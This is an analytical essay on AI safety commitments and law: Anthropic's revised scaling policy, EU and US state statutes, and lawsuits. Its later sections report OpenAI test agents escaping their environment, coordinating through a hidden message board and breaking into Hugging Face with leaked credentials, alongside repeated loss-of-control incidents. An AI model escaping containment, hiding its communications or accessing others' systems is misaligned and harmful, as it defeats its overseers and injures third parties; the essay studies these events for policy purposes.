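The promise always had an exception, though, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case for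 regulation to the US government.

Anthropic had relaxed other parts of the policy too. In the same revision it raised the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also decided that early signs of a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and nine months later it described the higher levels as "largely undefined". Anthropic was free to rewrite its policy and had replaced the 2023 text by then, so it would be hard to call this a breach.

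On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the more demanding future ones, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry that it would not commit to following alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally.

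Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have an extremely capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk, but its own safeguards are weaker. This resembles the strategy of a developer that will test if its rival tests, except that Anthropic has to judge for itself what its rivals are doing in private.

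#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that a developer gains nothing by pausing alone. If a careful company pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

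Anthropic (2026) also gives three reasons that have more to do with evidence and politics:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but better studies had not shown that it was high. By the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.
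- The US government had made competitiveness a priority, and safety had gained little traction in federal policy.
- Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible", and expects it to require help from the national security community.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to stop work, possibly for years, if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

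This is a serious problem whenever a company measures for itself whether the conditions that trigger its promise have been met. The worse the consequences of a finding would be for the company, the greater the temptation not to make it. One solution is to remove those consequences. Another is to have an outsider do the measuring, which would have let Anthropic keep the pause but would not have made the missing safeguards any easier to build.

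Karnofsky also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example with A and B, such a company might earn only 3 if everyone holds back, because restraint keeps it in second place, and 4 if everyone races. The threat of a race cannot deter it, because it prefers a race to shared restraint. An outside penalty could still deter it, but the penalty would have to average 6 instead of 3 when the rival tests.

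#### The critics' objections

Most of the prominent critics do not think Anthropic should have paused just because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks it was right to abandon it, but he objects that people had relied on it. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

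Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) recounts an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the policy change openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he argues that the company broke important promises and has made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other.

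Hubinger answers that he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic could not move them. Habryka is unpersuaded, because he thinks a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can cancel the commitment at any time. Other commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* say that people made career decisions based on the promise, and one points to the fortunes that Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, but in his post he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

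Not everybody had that impression. Before the change, the essay *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and think it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They also value the new reports, particularly for covering unreleased models. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adding any transparency. They suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises within its power to keep, such as a minimum level of staffing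 for its safety goals.

Most of the new arrangements rely on Anthropic to report on itself. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. In practice, the company has gone further. METR reviewed parts of its risk reporting in 2026, and a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Reviews like these raise *p*, but the policy does not guarantee most of them.

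Anthropic's practical reasons are stronger than its appeal to competition. It learned from experience that its tests were inconclusive and that a trigger with burdensome consequences can distort the measurements it depends on. By contrast, it had already anticipated in a 2023 footnote that rivals might race ahead, and had ruled that out as an excuse. The promise was also never tested in the hardest case. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, having to pause while others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too burdensome.

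The same policy provides the best evidence that a voluntary promise can change a developer's behavior. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become as good at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) without something like the policy. A public goal gave many departments with other priorities a reason to cooperate on the work. He attributes most of the effect to the embarrassment of missing a declared target and thinks the threat of a pause added little. This is testimony from someone who helped design such policies, but he also reports failures, including security work that may have gone into the wrong things.

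Anthropic says the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards was reasonable. It kept its promise at that level, but withdrew the promise at the level where keeping it might have meant losing its place at the frontier. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy after the February one, three of them from April and May 2026.

### A comparison from the chemical industry

None of this evidence shows what the companies would have done without promising anything. OpenAI might have scored 83 percent on the White House indicators without signing, because it had commercial reasons to test and describe its models. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers need similar companies that did not make it, or good records from before it was made. They have had both for an older programme in the chemical industry.

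In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Public trust in chemical manufacturers collapsed after the leak, and later that decade the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to endorse guiding principles and adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. At first they reported on their own progress, with no outside check and no real penalty for falling behind.

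Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on toxic emissions from thousands of American chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996 to compare members of the programme with other chemical companies, adjusting for each facility's size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

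Membership in the programme was not random, and companies that joined may have faced harder problems that the adjustments missed. Emissions fell across the industry during the period, and the programme may have contributed by spreading better practices to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its effect. The study measured pollution, so it is weaker evidence about the programme's other aims, such as preventing accidents.

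Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which should make it easier for them to watch each other and for journalists to watch them all. That could make promises easier to keep. But promises could also be harder to keep, because some AI developers think a short lead could be decisive, whereas a chemical company was unlikely to win the whole market by cutting its emissions slowly.

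King and Lenox could do their study only because US law required factories, from 1987, to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. This gave them figures from before the programme began and the same figures for companies that never joined. No equivalent reports exist for AI from the period when companies made their main promises. Almost all the leading American developers signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so there are hardly any non-signatories to compare them with. Apple signed a year after most of the others and scored lowest, but it differs from OpenAI in too many other ways for the gap between their scores to show much about the effect of signing. The best substitute would be internal records of what each company planned to do before it signed, but neither set of commitments requires companies to disclose them.

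## What does binding law require, and has it been enforced?

A few laws now require frontier developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, and some also require them to reduce those risks. The most important are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
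|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | No minimum | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
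| Applies from | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In early December 2026, only the European and Californian duties apply.

All four laws use computation as a stand-in for capability, but the EU's threshold is a tenth of the figure that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives for the three states. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls under the strictest European rules and none of the American ones. Passing the EU's threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can try to rebut it, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

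The revenue test, which the accounting firm KPMG (2026) lists for all three states, counts revenue from sales but not money from investors. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could therefore train an extremely capable model without having to publish a safety framework, though in California it would still have to report critical incidents.

### The European duties

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It then has four more duties:

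1. Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These aims are broad, so the Act is principle-based regulation. A provider can show that it complies by following an official code of practice.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider that withholds information or refuses access to a model.

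The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, too short a time to expect a finished case. A case may take much longer. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

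A more serious limitation is that the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Most of the known incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing. A provider has to deal with the systemic risks of a model it releases, but it is doubtful how far the Act covers an experimental model it never releases.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty called the Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and binds only the states that ratify it. Those states must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way. The convention contains no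 fines, and the states review one another's progress at a conference. It affects frontier developers only through any national laws it leads to.

### How SB 53 holds a developer to its own text

California's law doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. It works through a document that each large developer writes for itself:

1. The developer writes a safety framework on topics that the statute lists. These include the level of capability at which it would consider a model potentially catastrophic, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from models that it uses only internally.
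2. It publishes the framework and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks.
4. It follows the framework. A developer that departs from its own text breaks the law, as does one that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.
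5. If the developer fails in any of this, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The law firm Akerman compares the similar Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose their finances and leaves investors to judge whether the shares are worth buying. The comparison fits the disclosure requirements, but investors can refuse to buy. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, was not a customer that had assessed OpenAI's safety framework and accepted the risk. The duty to follow the framework therefore protects third parties more than the duty to publish it.

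That duty gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a developer can break a more specific framework in more ways. The list of compulsory topics limits this only a little, since a developer can cover every topic in general terms.

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could publicise its complaint but not take it to court, because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

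Under SB 53, a developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes its reasons. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of such a framework, the company could have removed it in February 2026, but the Attorney General could have enforced it until then.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, the New York legislature passed a much tougher bill than California's. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on deploying such models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and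 $3 million.

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences between the RAISE Act and SB 53 "minor but meaningful". New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, oversees developers. The state's Attorney General brings cases in court.

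Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other American jurisdiction requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York lawmakers removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

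Illinois's frontier AI safety law introduces its disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections in January 2027 and its framework and audit duties a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If they keep that promise, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois audit duty begins.

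Auditors in Illinois, like the Accord's, will check a company only against its own standards, so a vague framework would make the audit less useful too. But an auditor who works inside the company can find breaches that an Attorney General would never hear about, so an audit makes detection more likely, though it does not change the penalty.

### Congress and the states

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill uses the states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but lets officials adjust it as technology changes. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by an under secretary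 in the Department of Commerce.

The licensing would give a public authority some control over who counts as a competent auditor, which neither the Accord nor the Illinois law does. The under secretary could also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would make it harder to comply with a vague one.

The bill went to two House committees. In the Senate, opponents blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on 29 September 2026, the same day that the six companies signed the Accord. By mid-November, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported the one it was considering, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

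Restrepo identifies preemption as one of the questions that have held up federal AI policy for years. Congress can displace state law mainly by setting a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Most of the argument is about ceilings. Supporters, such as the Cato Institute, object to a patchwork of state rules. Opponents say a ceiling would remove the only binding American duties written specifically for frontier developers.

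The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for frontier models. Three states have passed such laws, with largely the same scope and definitions. A developer that reported every critical incident within 72 hours of discovering it would also meet California's ordinary deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes "signs of an emerging consensus" on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The complaint would be stronger if states set conflicting technical requirements, such as different tests a model must pass before release.

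The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws have had bipartisan opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

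Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then meet the state requirement by following the federal rule. A federal minimum standard could therefore reduce duplicate paperwork without abolishing state law.

### The first year of SB 53

The fullest review of California's SB 53 so far is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, November 2026). It describes the law as a way for a state to act before anyone knows which safeguards work best, because the law produces evidence for later legislation. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims.

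Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step." They say California still has to build more capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research, which could speed up progress dramatically. Basic choices remain open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should decide which incident reports deserve attention.

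The review is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53, so it is better evidence about the law's design than about whether companies obey it. Its writers know the subject well and have ties to both government and industry, as one now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

The law may already be leading companies to do more than it requires. Crowell & Moring describe one company's voluntary Frontier Governance Framework, designed to align with all three state laws, and see it as a sign that the industry may be adopting an emerging state standard. Writing one document for three states saves a company some work, so the framework shows that the laws shape what developers publish, but not that their models are safer.

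The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed a large gap in the reporting duty. Under SB 53, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, a developer has to report only harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

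The agents' two-and-a-half-day attack on another company therefore did not clearly trigger the duty to report. It seems to have injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, because the agents communicated through a hidden message board, but its lawyers could have argued that this did not count. A clause covering unauthorised access to other people's systems would have made the duty clear.

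### Two lawsuits over Hugging Face

The two main Californian cases over the attack rely largely on general laws that long predate frontier AI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's central argument: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

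Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by METR. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from their test environment by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool a month later. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later. The agents built a new message board, and on 10 and 11 July they began using leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one small part of its systems to controlling several clusters of servers.

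LASST says this broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone or something to access it, without permission. A state law in effect since January 2026 bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This could prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking on their own.

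The bar removes one defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Nobody at the company seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so LASST's best evidence is probably the timeline. If staff restarted the tests even though they knew on 5 July that agents had escaped, a court might decide that they knew what would follow. It might equally decide that they were only careless, which would not be enough.

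LASST must also show that it was itself injured, because the agents attacked a different company. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer under the state's Unfair Competition Law because it had spent staff time responding to the insurer's conduct. LASST seeks no damages, only court orders, including one that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's systems without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

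#### What California has to prove

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and a provision that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. Neither was written for AI, and the first page does not list SB 53.

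The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show fraud, Bonta has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI could reply that some of its statements were aspirations that nobody would take as guarantees, or that it had warned the public about the risks for years.

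A practice is "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks another law, so SB 53 could play an indirect role. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include the framework that SB 53 requires, the same facts could support a claim under both laws.

For the nuisance claim, Bonta must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that a community or a considerable number of people share. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On those facts alone, the attack looks like a wrong against one company and some of its customers. Bonta therefore stresses what could happen next, and Barmann reports that the complaint mentions power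 grids, hospital systems and financial institutions.

Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to treat a drug company's marketing of opioids as a public nuisance, because it thought this went too far beyond the law's traditional uses. The California precedent helps Bonta, but lead paint had already harmed children in many homes, whereas much of the harm in the OpenAI case has yet to occur.

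OpenAI's main public response is that Bonta "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reports that OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical reports since the attack. If every developer has the same problem, OpenAI might find it easier to argue that its precautions met the industry's normal standard, but a court could also conclude that this standard is too low.

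Other states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance among the legal grounds. In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to chatbot users when California filed its case.

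California's case is less than three weeks old, and its allegations are unproven. The state has shown that it is willing to use binding law against a frontier developer, but only a judgment or settlement would show that the law can change what the developer does.

### Does the law arrive too late?

In 2026, the law's scope was a bigger problem than the lag behind technology that critics describe. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it was designed around worse events than that attack. General laws, such as California's nuisance provisions, which date from 1872, can fill such gaps because they do not depend on a legislature predicting a particular kind of accident.

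Courts are slow for other reasons. They usually act after the harm, and a contested case can last for years, during which a developer might release several generations of models. The usual remedy is a temporary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial. But judges are cautious about halting a company's work on untested evidence, and the request in Florida is a large one.

The speed of the investigation is more encouraging. Bonta announced it in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. By comparison, the Accord's signatories took more than two months to agree on their first deadlines.

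### Staff and expertise

Regulators need staff who understand AI, but frontier developers can pay far higher salaries than a state government. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" two months before SB 53 took effect. Eight of his lawyers signed the complaint against OpenAI, while his office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law.

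States can share the work. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states had jointly demanded information about the attack. Lawmakers can also shift some of the cost to developers. Illinois will require them to undergo outside audits, and New York has placed its new office in a department that already charges the companies it supervises for much of its budget.

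Neither measure enables a state to do its own testing of frontier models, which Ziosi and colleagues consider one of California's main weaknesses. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to test them, but that right is useful only if the office can recruit people who know how.

### Who holds the information?

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Critics of regulation by law can argue that officials knew nothing about most of the incidents until the company told them. Defenders can reply that the company told the Attorney General about more than 50 incidents it had not disclosed to the public, and did so in an investigation backed by subpoenas, which no charter gives anyone the power to issue.

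If a company resists a subpoena, the state has to ask a court to enforce it, which takes time. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The lawsuit should help, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

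Sometimes the company does not have the information either. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Because SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report. A duty to monitor would close this loophole better than a shorter deadline. SB 53 nearly imposes one, because it requires developers to explain in a framework how they identify critical safety incidents, and then to follow that framework.

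Authorities can also learn about dangers from whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous reports. These provisions may matter more than the formal reporting duty, since OpenAI staff had reportedly raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack.

### The price of a breach

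In the earlier example, a developer gained $300 million by skipping safety tests while its rival carried them out. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. Even if the state detected every breach, the developer would still be $299 million ahead if the court treated them as one violation. The court would have to find about 300 separate violations to cancel the gain. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of its $500 million annual revenue.

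The European fine is large enough to change that calculation. A company with an annual turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million, so a breach worth $300 million would lose money on average if the chance of the maximum fine were more than one in three. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so that condition is hard to meet.

The penalty in California's suit depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents was one violation, the total would be only $400,000. If the court counted every Californian who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. There is precedent for this kind of counting. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated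 mostly by counting the individual pieces of misleading marketing material the company had distributed.

Besides fines, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it develops models. An injunction requiring the company to test dangerous models only in properly isolated environments could slow its work for years. A developer might treat a $1 million penalty as a business expense, but it would be in contempt of court if it ignored an injunction.

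## How can a voluntary promise acquire legal force?

When a company publishes a charter, its promises are statements to customers and investors, and they can also become terms of a contract or evidence of what a careful company does. General law attaches consequences to each of these, and a legislature can add more, but no court will enforce a charter merely because a company signed it.

### Deceiving customers

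Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the main American statute against deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to influence their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Customers cannot sue under section 5 themselves, but most states have similar statutes, including the one California is using against OpenAI.

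The FTC has enforced voluntary promises, mostly about privacy, since the late 1990s. Few American websites had a legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but a site that published one and ignored it was deceiving its users. The usual remedy is an order to stop, which often lasts 20 years. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. A company may pay nothing for a first offence, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of recovering money.

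The FTC has used section 5 against small AI companies. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 to settle a case over claims it had never tested. No frontier developer has yet lost a case over a safety promise, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and agents that got out of their test environments.

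Zweifel-Keegan also thinks the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the White House Accord. This is plausible for specific commitments. If a company announced that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the statement would be false, but the FTC would still have to show that it mattered to customers. That is easier with a bank buying an AI system than with someone using a free chatbot. A general promise to take responsibility for safety would be much harder to prove false.

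The FTC's attitude matters too. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, dissented in 2024 when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency has since vacated the order. But that case concerned what customers might do with the tool, so it is a poor guide to how the FTC would treat a developer that misdescribed its own testing.

### Contracts and government purchasing

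A customer can make a developer's safety promise legally binding by having it written into their contract. If the developer breaks the term, the customer can claim damages for its losses and, if the breach is serious, end the contract. Courts occasionally order a company to do what it promised. Most such contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know how many cover safety testing.

A promise to the whole world is harder to enforce, because a contract normally requires each side to give something. Courts do sometimes enforce one, however. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show that it was serious. In 1892 an English court made the company pay the reward to Louisa Carlill, who had caught influenza after following the directions.

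American courts can also enforce a promise without a bargain if the company should have expected people to rely on it, someone did rely on it, and not enforcing it would be unjust. A person who took a job at Anthropic because of its promise to pause would come closer to meeting this test than a member of the public would. But Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, so a court might well find that relying on the promise was unreasonable.

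Elon Musk sued OpenAI for breach of contract in 2024. He argued that emails and the organisation's founding documents together formed a "Founding Agreement", which OpenAI denied existed. Musk withdrew the complaint before the court ruled on this, and later filed a revised case in federal court.

Governments are customers with unusual bargaining power. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order required contracts to make suppliers that failed to comply pay for removing their models. These principles are as vague as most of those in charters, but a supplier that signs such a contract can lose money for violating them. Governments can also use their buying power against a developer's own safety limits. In February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused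 to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

A supplier that knowingly bills the US government while hiding a breach of an important contract term may also violate the False Claims Act. The Justice Department can sue for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The rocket manufacturer Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. There is no well-known case of this kind about a frontier developer's safety promises, although a developer's staff would be well placed to bring one.

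### Negligence

Someone injured by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The remedy is compensation, although courts often refuse it for purely financial losses.

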